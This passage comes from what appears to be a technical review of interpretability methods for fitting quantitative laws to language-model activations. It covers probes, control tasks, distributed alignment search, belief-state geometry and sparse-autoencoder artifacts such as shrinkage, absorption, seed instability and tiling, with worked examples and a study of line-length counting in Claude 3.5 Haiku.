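The exponent is higher with PLS than with PCA for every model. For Mistral, the two methods lead to opposite conclusions, although the PLS value has a standard deviation of 8.28. The comparison also changes the layer as well as the method, because AlQuabeh and colleagues reported the layer with the most explained variance for PCA and the layer with the best R² for PLS, and these differ for all six models. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the PCA projection barely orders the numbers (rank correlation 0.41), so its β means little.

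AlQuabeh and colleagues attribute the gap to the labels, which pull the PLS projection towards even spacing. An extreme case shows how strong this pull can be. Suppose that a layer represents each group of numbers by its own unit vector, at right angles to all the others, so the groups have no order. With equal group sizes, the covariance of the activations with the label is proportional to

(x₁ − x̄)e₁ + (x₂ − x̄)e₂ + …

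where eᵢ is the vector for group i, xᵢ its average number and x̄ the overall mean. Reading along this direction puts group i at a position proportional to xᵢ − x̄. PLS thus returns a perfect, evenly spaced number line with β = 10. With log x as the label, it would return β = 1 from the same activations.

PCA can also bias the fit, even though it does not use the labels. If the activation for each power of ten is one random step away from the last, the first component is half a cosine wave, as in the previous section. The gaps between successive powers are symmetric around the middle, and the fitted β is 1. Each power of ten also adds a digit, so the line might track a number's length instead of its size.

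To check whether length explains the ordering of numbers, the experimenters repeated the analysis on random letter strings of matching lengths. In GPT-2 Large, PCA did not order the strings by length (rank correlation 0.11, against 0.95 for numbers). In Pythia and Mistral, it ordered them almost as well as numbers, at 0.89. The first component explained more variance for numbers than for letter strings in every model, but length remains a plausible part of the explanation in Pythia and Mistral.

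Cacioli compared the distances between activation vectors, without projecting them, for all 325 pairs of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. In each of the upper 16 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, differences in log x predicted these distances better than differences in x. At the best Llama layers, R² was 0.83 to 0.88 for the logarithm and 0.14 to 0.32 for x. The logarithm also accounted for 55–63% of the variation in distance, compared with 8–15% for the number of digits. These results are better evidence for compression than a probe's success because the distances do not depend on labels.

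However, it does not establish a logarithmic coordinate, because Cacioli acknowledges that any smooth compression would produce similar results. Cacioli planned to look for periodic structure only if the fits were poor, and so never ran that analysis. Circles of the kind described in the previous section could still be present.

Cacioli presents the result as settling a conflict with *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024), but that paper trained its probes to predict log₂x in all its experiments, for numerical stability. The word "linearly" in its title describes the readout and does not imply that the numbers are evenly spaced.

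### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with random labels. Their real task was to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

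| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equivalent on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer can learn nearly any labelling of the words. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, a common form of regularisation, did not reliably help.

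*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) adapted the idea to numerical labels by shuffling the targets ten times and reporting 1 − (probe error)/(control error). A probe error of 5 and a control error of 20 give 0.75.

A high score on a control task may reflect rich activations instead of an overly powerful probe, because activations usually identify the word and a random label is a function of the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that activations cannot contain the answers to a random task. It found that a prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on a random control task, although other tests suggested that this type of probe learned little by itself.

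For a quantitative law, fully random labels are also too easy to beat as a control. No probe can predict a random label for a number it has never seen, so splitting the data by number already rules out this kind of memorisation. A harder control keeps the structure that the probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested whether probes could tell useful hidden states from useless ones. States earlier in a chain of reasoning were useful more often, so the paper trained control probes on labels shuffled only among states at the same position, using the same penalty as for the real probes. All 50 real probes still beat this control.

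For probes trained on numbers, shuffling labels only among numbers with the same number of digits shows whether the probe uses more than the number's length. Other smooth functions of the number are also useful controls. If a probe predicts x² or a random smooth curve as well as it predicts log x, its success does not support a logarithmic law.

### Reading directions and signal directions

A probe's weights show how to extract a signal, which need not be the direction along which the signal changes the activations. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a simple example. Let

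h₁ = s + d and h₂ = d

where s is the signal and d an unrelated disturbance. The ideal probe is h₁ − h₂, with weights w = (1, −1). The weights are equally large, but h₂ contains no trace of s. Its only use is to cancel the disturbance.

To recover the signal direction a, multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the activations, Σ, and divide by the variance of the readout:

a = Σw/Var(w·h)

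If s and d are independent, Σw is (Var(s), 0) and a is (1, 0), which correctly leaves out h₂. For a least-squares probe, a is proportional to the covariance of h with the label. The directions w and a coincide only in special cases, such as when the coordinates of h are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

In another of their examples, the coordinate without the signal gets twice the weight of the coordinate with it. Using both raises the correlation with the label from 0.83 to 0.92, although the coordinate without the signal has a correlation of only 0.04 by itself.

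This affects how to describe and test a law. In the example with s and d, h₁ − h₂ equals s, so it is the right variable for a formula. But adding (1, −1) to the activations to test the effect of s raises s by 2 and also lowers d by 1, so either could cause a change in the output. Adding (1, 0) raises s by 1 and leaves d unchanged. Researchers should therefore use w to measure the variable and a to intervene on it.

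The first PLS component is proportional to the covariance of h with the label, so it is already a signal direction. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024) used it to edit numerical attributes, such as birth years, inside a Llama model. Cacioli instead moved activations along the weights of a ridge probe. At layer 5 of Llama, this changed the model's comparisons of quantities about four times as much as moving along random directions. At layer 23, where the distances matched a logarithm best, the ratio was only 1.2. The effects were small (about 3 percentage points at layer 5), and the data included too few numbers to determine the direction. Still, a clear logarithmic geometry in a layer is not enough evidence that the model uses it to compare quantities.

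### Directions trained by intervention

Distributed alignment search trains a direction on the effects of interventions instead of on a label. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced it. The researcher first proposes an algorithm that the network might be carrying out, with named internal variables. Suppose that one variable is the first of two numbers to be added. The search then works as follows:

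1. Run the network on a base input, such as 3 + 4, and a source input, such as 8 + 1.
2. Rotate both activation vectors with a trainable matrix R.
3. Copy the first k rotated coordinates from the source into the base, then undo the rotation.
4. Let the network finish. If those k coordinates hold the first number, the answer should now be 8 + 4 = 12.
5. Use gradient descent to adjust R so that the answers match the algorithm's more often.

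Researchers score the result by how well the network's outputs after such swaps match the algorithm's. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that if every variable has a perfect score, all possible interventions have the same effect in the network and the algorithm. In the original method, the researcher sets k, the size of the subspace, by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns k along with the subspace, and applies the method to Alpaca, a language model.

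This method avoids part of a probe's circularity. Swapping x between two inputs is the same operation as swapping log x, so training does not impose a scale. If k = 1, one can plot the learned coordinate against the number on new inputs, and training will not have targeted the shape of any curve that appears. One can also set the coordinate halfway between its values for 10 and 1,000. A network that spaces numbers evenly should then behave as if the number were 505, and one that spaces them logarithmically as if it were 100. If k is larger, the swaps determine only the subspace, and the axes inside it remain arbitrary.

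The researcher still chooses the variable, and even a perfect score does not guarantee that it is the simplest description. The original paper found perfect alignments for two variables, one for whether two items are equal and the other for whether one word entails another. The entailment representation consisted of separate representations of the two words, but the equality representation did not decompose this way.

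Some versions allow any invertible map in place of the rotation, but unrestricted nonlinear maps make the test too easy to pass, as a later section explains. Swaps can also create activation vectors unlike those the network normally produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) studies this problem. If the answer changes correctly after such a swap, the change may depend on a computation that the network does not use on ordinary inputs.

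### Belief states predicted in advance

The best defence against circularity is a theory that determines the label before anyone looks at the activations. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used such a theory in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, where they trained transformers on artificial text from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each move. A predictor sees only the tokens, so to predict well it must keep track of the probability of each hidden state. These probabilities together are its belief state.

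One of their examples emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. At the start, an observer gives each of the three phases a probability of ⅓. After seeing a 0, the "emit 1" phase has probability ⅔ and the "emit 0" phase has ⅓, since the 0 could have been the random bit. A second 0 makes the observer certain that a 1 comes next. In general, a belief η (a row of probabilities) changes after token x to

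η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾/(ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

where T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probabilities of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state, and 1 is a column of ones.

The process Mess3 has three hidden states, so every belief is a point in a triangle, and the reachable points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues computed the belief for each input and fit a linear regression from the 64 coordinates of the final residual stream to that belief. The projected activations closely reproduced the fractal.

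With a probe for numbers, a researcher can try x, log x and x² and report whichever works. Here the theory gives one target for each input, and the regression can only project, stretch and shift the activations. The three probabilities add up to 1, so the regression has 130 free parameters for mapping the activations from every possible input sequence. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) adds that the theory gives the number of dimensions and the rule for updating beliefs, so both can be checked quantitatively.

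Controls are still needed despite the prediction. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. When the experimenters shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, so the regression alone does not produce the fractal. But shuffling also breaks the regular relationship between beliefs and tokens, so this control does not rule out that a rich record of recent tokens would be enough for the regression to recover the fractal. The comparison with earlier stages of training is more informative, because the fractal appeared only gradually as the model learned, while the architecture and the regression stayed the same.

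Another explanation is that the probe is recovering the model's next-token predictions. For Mess3, no linear probe can rule this out, because beliefs and next-token probabilities are linearly equivalent, as *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) points out. Shai and colleagues therefore also used a process with 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the projected activations matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token probabilities. This comparison is biased towards beliefs because the projection was fitted to them. The projection also worked only when fitted to the concatenated activations of all layers, a result the theory allowed but did not specifically predict.

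The 2026 paper tested the theory more severely. It gave ordinary pretrained language models text from 40 hidden Markov models, trained probes on 1,000 positions and tested them on 4,000 others. For each process, the theory predicts how much belief information should remain after accounting for next-token probabilities and other controls. The measured amounts followed these predictions across the 40 processes. Merely trying labels until one worked would give no reason to expect this pattern.

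*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) derives how a network's architecture should alter the geometry. It predicts departures from ideal belief updating caused by how attention combines information, and traces them to specific circuits. This goes further than Shai and colleagues, who showed that beliefs are linearly readable but did not test whether the network computes them by Bayesian updating.

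The hidden process behind natural text is unknown, so there are no exact beliefs to use as labels. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) avoids this problem by generating realistic text influenced by a hidden variable with known rules. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead searches pretrained models for groups of latents whose activations fill a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. It warns that several latents can also produce this shape by covering different parts of one variable, without representing a mixture of beliefs. Only one of its candidate groups had support from both prediction and intervention.

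## Fitting on sparse-autoencoder latents

Training a sparse autoencoder requires no labels, so a law fitted to its latents cannot simply reproduce a label that the researcher chose. The latents are also meant to separate variables that neurons mix. Suppose a neuron's value rises by 0.5n when the prompt contains the number n and by 4 when the text is in French. Any formula for this neuron needs both terms, but if an autoencoder had one latent for the number and another for French, each latent's law would need only one.

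The conditions for sparse recovery described earlier assume an ideal solver, whereas a trained encoder only takes a linear reading and applies a threshold. In the earlier example, three features lie 120 degrees apart and two of them are active at strength 1. An ideal solver recovers both strengths, but an encoder that reads along the feature directions returns ½ for each. No choice of weights and offset makes a linear encoder with a threshold return the correct strengths for every combination. Latents can therefore distort a law even if the dictionary contains the right directions.

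### Fitting firing and strength separately

A latent is zero on most inputs, so its law has two parts: when it fires, and how strongly. For an input quantity x, the procedure is:

1. Record the latent's value on all the chosen inputs, including the zeros.
2. Fit the probability that it fires at each x, with logistic regression or a simple cut-off.
3. Fit its strength using only the inputs on which it fires.
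4. Multiply the two results to get the average value at each x.
5. If the law predicts an output from latents, add the reconstruction error as one more variable.

Fitting a single line to a latent can obscure both where it becomes active and how its value changes once it is active. Suppose a latent equals 0.1x when x is above 50 and is zero otherwise, with x spread evenly from 0 to 100. A straight line through all the data has a fairly high R² of 0.86, but its slope is 0.125 and it predicts negative values below x = 20. Fitting the latent's on/off state and its active values separately gives the correct cut-off of 50 and slope of 0.1.

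A latent's activation strength may also carry less information than a formula suggests. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested this on autoencoders trained on SmolLM2, a small language model. They showed a larger model five excerpts that all activated the same latent. Four came from the same decile of activation strength and the fifth from a different one. The larger model had to find the odd one out, and guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

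A language model picked out the odd excerpt 51% of the time when the other four were from the strongest tenth of activations and the odd one was from the weakest. When the roles were reversed, accuracy fell to about 13%. This suggests that strong and weak activations often differ in content, but the asymmetry would be unexpected if most latents measured a quantity on an even scale. However, a language model reading text could easily miss a numerical relation such as a logarithm.

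### Shrinkage and thresholds

The standard autoencoder's penalty on the sum of the latents, called an L1 penalty, lowers their values. If one feature is active at strength x, and its decoder direction has length 1, the best value of z minimises (x − z)² + λz, which gives

z = x − λ/2

or zero if x is below λ/2. With λ = 0.4, true strengths of 0.4 and 0.8 become 0.2 and 0.6. A doubling now looks like a tripling, and a power law fitted to these two points has an exponent of 1.58 instead of 1. Between 4 and 8 the exponent is 1.04. On logarithmic axes, shrinkage therefore shows up as a line that steepens towards small values. A law of the form a log n + b only loses a constant.

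Keeping the same active latents but refitting their values by ordinary least squares on their decoder directions undoes the shrinkage. This restores z = x here and gives the correct strengths of 1 and 1 in the example with three directions.

Another option is an autoencoder that does not penalise size. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared several types on the same layer of GPT-2. The L1 type explained 83.3% of the variance with 62 active latents per token, while a TopK autoencoder, which keeps only the k largest values, explained 89.2% with 64. Shrinkage probably accounts for some of the gap. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, penalise the ratio of a latent's summed absolute values to the square root of its summed squares. Halving every value leaves that ratio unchanged,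 so shrinking the values does not reduce the penalty.

Every type still has a threshold below which a latent is set to zero. In a TopK autoencoder, this threshold varies by input. With k = 64, for example, a latent with a pre-activation of 2 is active if the 64th-largest pre-activation is 1.5 but is set to zero if the 64th-largest is 2.5. The BatchTopK variant sets one threshold for the whole batch during training, so a latent's value then depends on unrelated inputs in the same batch.

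The threshold also biases the fit for strength. Suppose the reading is x plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, and the latent reports it only when it exceeds 2:

| True x | Share of inputs on which the latent fires | Average value when it fires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2.37 |
| 1 | 16% | 2.53 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.80 |
| 3 | 84% | 3.29 |
| 4 | 98% | 4.06 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 5.00 |

The underlying law is a straight line with a slope of 1, but the last column flattens near the threshold because it includes only inputs that noise has lifted above the threshold. A symbolic search would probably return a curve. Fitting the encoder's reading before the threshold, w_i·h + b_i, avoids this problem because that reading exists for every input. Far below the threshold, however, the reading may stop tracking the feature, since it has no effect on the reconstruction there. Alternatively, censored regression can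 estimate the line by treating each zero as an unknown value below 2.

### Splitting and absorption

As a dictionary grows, one latent tends to split into several, which reduces the error without activating more latents. Suppose a feature points in slightly different directions in two contexts, with a cosine of 0.9 between them. A single latent along the middle direction misses 5% of the squared length in each context. Two latents, one per context, miss nothing, and only one needs to be active at a time.

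When a feature splits across several latents, a law fitted to one of them appears to hold on some inputs and vanish on others with the same x. The two groups of inputs differ in a second property, such as context. Fitting the same law in dictionaries of several sizes shows whether splitting has occurred. If it has, one can add the split latents' contributions along a shared direction and fit the law to the sum.

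Absorption is harder to notice. A specific latent takes over part of a general latent's role, and the general latent does not fire where the specific one does. Suppose a latent represents numbers in general, along direction a, and the token "100" also has its own feature along s, at right angles to a. If both have strength 1, separate latents incur a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A single latent along (a + s)/√2 reconstructs the same activation at strength √2, for a penalty of 1.41λ. In a TopK autoencoder, it uses one of the k places instead of two. In both cases, training favours the merged latent, and reconstructing "100" no longer requires the general latent to fire.

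The resulting law has gaps. Suppose the general latent equals 0.1n for the whole numbers from 1 to 100, except at the ten multiples of 10, where it is zero because their own latents have absorbed it. A straight line fitted to all 100 points has a slope of 0.087 and an R² of 0.65, although 90 of the points lie exactly on a line of slope 0.1. These gaps occur at particular inputs, whatever value the law predicts there, unlike gaps caused by the threshold, which occur where the predicted value is small.

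Listing the inputs where the formula predicts a large value but the latent is inactive will usually reveal the pattern. The reconstruction ĥ still contains the missing amount, so projecting ĥ onto the general latent's direction can recover it. On "100", the merged latent contributes √2 × 1/√2 = 1 along a, which is the correct strength. The projection also picks up interference from other latents, so it is best to check it against the inputs where the general latent does fire. Dooms and colleagues cite work by Chanin and colleagues on splitting and absorption to argue that a latent's meaning depends on which other latents are active with it.

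### The part that the dictionary leaves out

The autoencoders that Gerasimov and colleagues compared left between 10% and 17% of the variance unexplained. Let ε = h − ĥ be this error. If an output depends linearly on the activations, y = v·h, then

y = v·b + z₁(v·d₁) + … + z_m(v·d_m) + v·ε

where b is the decoder's constant vector. Leaving out the last term does more than lower R². Shrinkage, for instance, puts an error of λ/2 along a latent's direction whenever that latent is active, so ε is correlated with the latents and omitting it biases their coefficients. Including v·ε as a variable corrects this and shows how much of the output the latents fail to explain. When the output is a nonlinear function of h, one can run the rest of the network on h and on ĥ and compare the results.

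An autoencoder can reconstruct activations accurately overall and still lose a particular law. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on a model that summarises each particle event in 256 numbers. Its reconstructions had an R² of 0.994. Each coordinate was scaled to variance 1, so the missing 0.6% equals the variance of about one and a half coordinates, and a law encoded along one direction could fall entirely within it.

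The probe results suggest that the latents lost some information. A linear probe predicted how concentrated an event's light was with an R² of 0.60 from the original activations, but only 0.51 from all the latents together. For three other properties, the two scores were within 0.01 of each other. The same comparison works for any quantity x, and training a probe on ε alone shows whether the dictionary has left out something that depends on x.

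### Latents that change with the random seed

Two autoencoders trained on the same activations can reconstruct them equally well with different latents. Gerasimov and colleagues attribute this finding to another 2025 paper, Paulo and Belrose's *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*. To measure these differences latent by latent, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. They used the same data in the same order for every run and varied only the starting weights.

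Two latents counted as a match if the cosine between their decoder directions was at least 0.7. A latent counted as stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and as unstable if it had one in at most 5%.

| Autoencoder | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
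| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU (one learned threshold per latent) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

With more training, the unstable share fell but levelled off at about 8%. Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing unstable latents did much less damage to reconstruction and next-token prediction than removing stable ones, even when the experimenters removed four times as many.

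The cosine threshold of 0.7 for calling a latent "stable" is loose for fitting a quantitative law. It corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, and projecting a feature onto a direction at that angle recovers only 0.7 of its strength. Two matched latents may therefore follow laws of the same form with coefficients that differ by 30%.

The subspace spanned by the unstable latents was more reproducible than the latents themselves. The directions that captured most of the unstable latents in one run also captured most of those in the others. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the unstable latents effectively occupied about 60% of the available dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would capture 60% of a typical direction's squared length.

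Gerasimov and colleagues isolated the mechanism better with a synthetic test, in which they built activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had generic directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run. The 20 reappeared about 25% of the time, although the autoencoders did find the plane. Principal components of equal variance present the same difficulty, and in both cases the solution is to fit the law to all the coordinates of the subspace together instead of to one latent or component in it.

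The neutrino study gives an example with known physical quantities. Across four seeds, the reconstruction R² stayed within 0.0001 of 0.9937. All four dictionaries had a latent for bright events with little noise, but that latent passed all the controls in only three of them. A latent for noisy events passed in only one. A paper that proposes a law about a single latent should at least repeat the fit in several dictionaries and report the law's form and the range of each coefficient.

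### How latents cut up a continuous quantity

Many quantities trace a curve through activation space, unlike the features discussed so far, which each have one direction. A sparse autoencoder often covers such a curve with latents that are each active on a short stretch of it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) calls this tiling.

Suppose that ten latents cover a quantity x from 0 to 100. They peak at 5, 15, … and 95 with a value of 1 and fall in a straight line to 0 at their neighbours' peaks, except that the two end latents stay at 1 out to the ends of the range. The latent that peaks at 45 follows an exact law between 35 and 55:

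z = 1 − |x − 45|/10

Yet the latent's correlation with x is only −0.07, because x is as likely to be above 45 as below it when the latent fires. A more flexible formula hardly helps, because x averages 45 when the latent fires and 51.25 when it does not, so no function of the latent's value can explain more than 0.75% of the variance of x.

The ten latents together recover x almost perfectly. If each latent is weighted by the position of its peak, as with the ten neurons in the section on probes, the weighted sum has an R² of 0.999, with errors only in the outermost five units at each end.

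Tiling removes the differences in length that a search for short laws depends on. Outputs equal to x, x² and log x each need ten terms, with different weights, so the formula for the linear law is no shorter than that for any other smooth curve. The family is also hard to spot from pairwise correlations, which in this example are 0.12 for neighbouring latents and −0.18 for all other middle pairs.

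The alternative to tiling, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture, is for the same few latents to fire along the whole curve and together span the subspace that contains it. Their values then vary smoothly with x. Bhalla and colleagues prove that an ideal sparse solver will capture a curve in k dimensions if the reconstruction is accurate, k of the decoder directions span the subspace, and no two directions in the dictionary overlap by more than 1/(2k − 1). That limit is 1/3 for a plane and 1/11 for six dimensions.

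Training often favours tiling instead, because spanning six dimensions can take six active latents on every input, while two neighbouring latents are enough to locate a point on a well-tiled curve. In a synthetic test with known curves and surfaces in 128 dimensions and a dictionary of 512 latents, capture was best with about four active latents. When fewer were active, unrelated groups of latents shared each shape. When more were active, many redundant latents fired at every point, some selective and some not, which the paper calls dilution. The law that a single latent follows can therefore depend on how many latents the autoencoder is trained to activate, a setting unrelated to the network.

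Bhalla and colleagues find such families without labels by recording which latents fire together and which exclude each other, then fitting an Ising model, a physics model in which each pair of on-off units has a coupling strength. In the synthetic test, the resulting groups matched the true shapes. They also found that comparing decoder directions may not be enough to identify a family. Once a family is known, the law can be fitted to a position along the curve or to coordinates of the subspace, which replaces ten bumps with one or a few variables.

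### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) describe the same computation in terms of both latents and a curve. When text has a fixed line width, a language model has to predict where each line breaks, although its input contains no character counts. The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line.

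A linear probe predicted the number of characters since the last line break with an R² of 0.985, which suggests that a single direction represents the count. But in a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, ten of the 10 million latents responded to the count. Each fired over its own range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and usually two were active at a time. The ranges were wider at higher counts.

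The experimenters then averaged the activations at each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components explained 95% of the variance of these averages, and in that subspace the averages lay along a twisting curve. Reconstructing the averages from the ten latents alone reproduced the curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction.

The twists may be an effect of projection. Gurnee and colleagues show that when points resemble only their neighbours, projecting them into few dimensions produces ripples, much like the false oscillations in principal components discussed earlier. A sine fitted to one of the six components would therefore not show that the model counts in cycles.

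Interventions show that the model uses the subspace. Removing it raised the loss substantially only where the next token was a line break. In another test, the prompt's last line had 42 characters. Within the six dimensions only, replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

The curve pays off in explaining how the model compares the count i with the line width j. Some attention heads rotate one curve so that it lines up with the other at an offset. A circle gives a simplified version of the calculation. If the head places i at angle w(i + δ) and j at angle wj, their dot product is

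cos w(i + δ − j)

which peaks when j − i = δ, that is, when δ characters remain. On a straight number line, a dot product would give a multiple of ij, which has no such peak. This explains why a single direction would not suffice for the task, despite the probe's R² of 0.985.

Expressed in latents, the same comparison is a table of weights between two families, with up to 100 entries if each family has ten members. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra length of such descriptions a "complexity tax". But they used the latents to find the curve. Their earlier attempts with one-dimensional probes had failed, partly because they did not yet know which quantities the model tracked.

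A single head can't measure the remaining space because its output is similar for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Several heads with different offsets resolve this ambiguity together. A law fitted to one head would miss their combined output, in which two principal components explain 92% of the variance.

Dictionaries of three sizes produced latents with very similar ranges, and Gurnee and colleagues conclude that this tiling is in some sense canonical. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one family of latents in one model. They also found some splitting, in which three latents fired over roughly the same range of counts, but one did so at all line widths, another mainly in wide text, and the third mainly near the end of the line.

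The count also depends on the kind of text. Inserting "@@", a marker used in listings of code changes, diverted the attention of the counting heads and disrupted line-break prediction. Any formula for the count therefore holds only for the kind of text on which it was fitted.

### Autoencoders with quadratic latents

Instead of grouping latents afterwards, Dooms and colleagues change what a latent can represent. In their bilinear autoencoders, a latent is a weighted sum of squared readings:

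z = λ₁(v₁·h)² + λ₂(v₂·h)² + …

where the directions v_j are at right angles to each other. A circle of radius r around zero shows the benefit. If v₁ and v₂ span its plane and both weights are 1, then z = r² everywhere on the circle, so one latent responds to the whole shape. Ordinary latents cannot be negative, and at least three are needed to reach every point of such a circle.

The autoencoder reconstructs the table of all products h_i h_j instead of the vector h itself. If h has 1,000 coordinates, the table has a million entries, but training doesn't have to build it, because the dot product of the tables for two vectors h and g equals (h·g)².

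A law should be fitted to the readings v₁·h and v₂·h, which the latent identifies as belonging together, and not to z itself. Because z is constant around the circle, it indicates that the concept is present but not where on the circle the input lies. Squaring also changes the form of a law. If a direction carries log n, the latent returns (log n)², and values of 3 and −3 become indistinguishable. When the weights λ₁ and λ₂ are equal, any rotation of v₁ and v₂ gives the same latent, so the phase of a wave fitted to the readings is arbitrary.

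Dooms and colleagues report that latents combining several squared readings improved reconstruction in language models. Autoencoders with different structural constraints also found the same subspaces even though their dictionary entries differed, which parallels the result on random seeds. Their illustrations include a latent in the language model Qwen 3.5 that fires on years and spreads them out in three dimensions. They picked this example by hand, and a clear picture of a curve does not test a formula for it.

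### Latents, components and probes on known physical quantities

For most concepts in a language model, nobody has exact values to compare with. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues avoided this problem by studying PolarBERT, a transformer that processes simulated events from IceCube, a neutrino telescope in the Antarctic ice. Each event is a series of light pulses, and the model estimates the direction the neutrino came from. Brightness, timing and the share of unreliable pulses are known for every event.

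The dictionary had 1,024 latents, with an average of 16 active per event, and was tested on events not used to train it. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen event of the target class ranks above one from the contrasting class, so guessing would score 0.5. The best principal component for comparison was the tenth, which combined brightness and cleanliness in one direction.

| Target | Latent | Tenth component |
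|---|---|---|
| Bright events with few unreliable pulses | 0.911 | 0.846 |
| Events dominated by unreliable pulses | 0.840 | 0.847 |
| Bright events in general | 0.532 | 0.848 |

The latents did better in one comparison, equally well in another and much worse in the third. In the third, the latent's average value rose with brightness, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but in another sample its value on individual events had a rank correlation with brightness of only 0.05. A formula fitted to the binned averages would have looked excellent even though the latent was nearly useless for individual events. Reporting R² on single inputs as well as on averages guards against this.

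Probes gave a clearer result. For several properties of an event's shape, the experimenters compared probes on the original 256 coordinates, probes on all the latents, and the best single latent:

| Property | R², original activations | R², all latents | R², best latent | Latents needed for 90% of the all-latent R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.36 | 32 |
| Vertical spread | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 256 |
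| Concentration of light | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 256 |
| Straightness in space and time | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 128 |

The counts in the last column are upper limits, because the selection method does not always find the smallest set. But symbolic regression cannot fit a law that needs dozens of latents as variables, while a probe supplies the same information as one number. The probe had an advantage because it was trained on the property itself. The results also depended on the layer. A latent in layer 2 identified an event's depth with a score of 0.986, but no latent in the final layer scored above 0.598.

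These tests measure how well a coordinate predicts a quantity, which is related to, but not the same as, how short the law in that coordinate is. They also show that the latent for bright, clean events is zero on about 86% of events, so no formula in that latent alone can rank those events against each other.

The same latent also shows that an activation-to-output law depends on the output. Setting it to zero changed the error of the direction estimate by 0.034 degrees, about as much as removing an unrelated latent. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained a second output on the same activations to predict the size of that error. Removing the latent multiplied the sum of the predicted error and one degree by about 1.36.

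Scaling the general brightness latent also gave a misleading curve. The error of the direction estimate was smallest at the latent's natural value and rose on both sides, forming a V. A formula fitted to that curve would describe the damage done by pushing activations away from their usual values, because increasing the latent did not affect the direction estimate as a brighter event would.

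## Learning the basis together with the law

Using neurons, principal components, probes or latents fixes the coordinates before the search for a formula begins. If the formula is long, either the network follows no short law or the coordinates are wrong. One can instead search for coordinates in which the law is short, either during training or afterwards. This search has much more freedom than a fit in a fixed basis, so a short formula is weaker evidence.

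### Limiting what a network can pass on

The spring law described earlier, which stayed recognisable after the coordinates were mixed, comes from a line of work that Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues began in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020). They trained the same two-part networks, called graph networks, on simulated particles. Below, e is the message between two particles, and φ is the part of the network that computes a particle's acceleration from its summed messages and its own properties v.

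Their derivation shows why the messages should contain the forces. Ignore mass, so that acceleration equals force, and assume that the network is exactly right for any number of neighbours:

1. With one neighbour, φ(v, e₁) = f₁, the force from that neighbour.
2. With two neighbours, forces add, so φ(v, e₁ + e₂) = f₁ + f₂.
3. Combining these gives φ(v, e₁ + e₂) = φ(v, e₁) + φ(v, e₂), so φ is linear in the messages.
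4. If a message has as many components as the force, φ must be invertible to produce every possible force. Each message is then a linear mixture of the components of the force.

The simulations had four or eight particles. A network trained on only one of these particle counts can also add a constant to every message and subtract the total later, which may be why the fitted formulas contain small constants.

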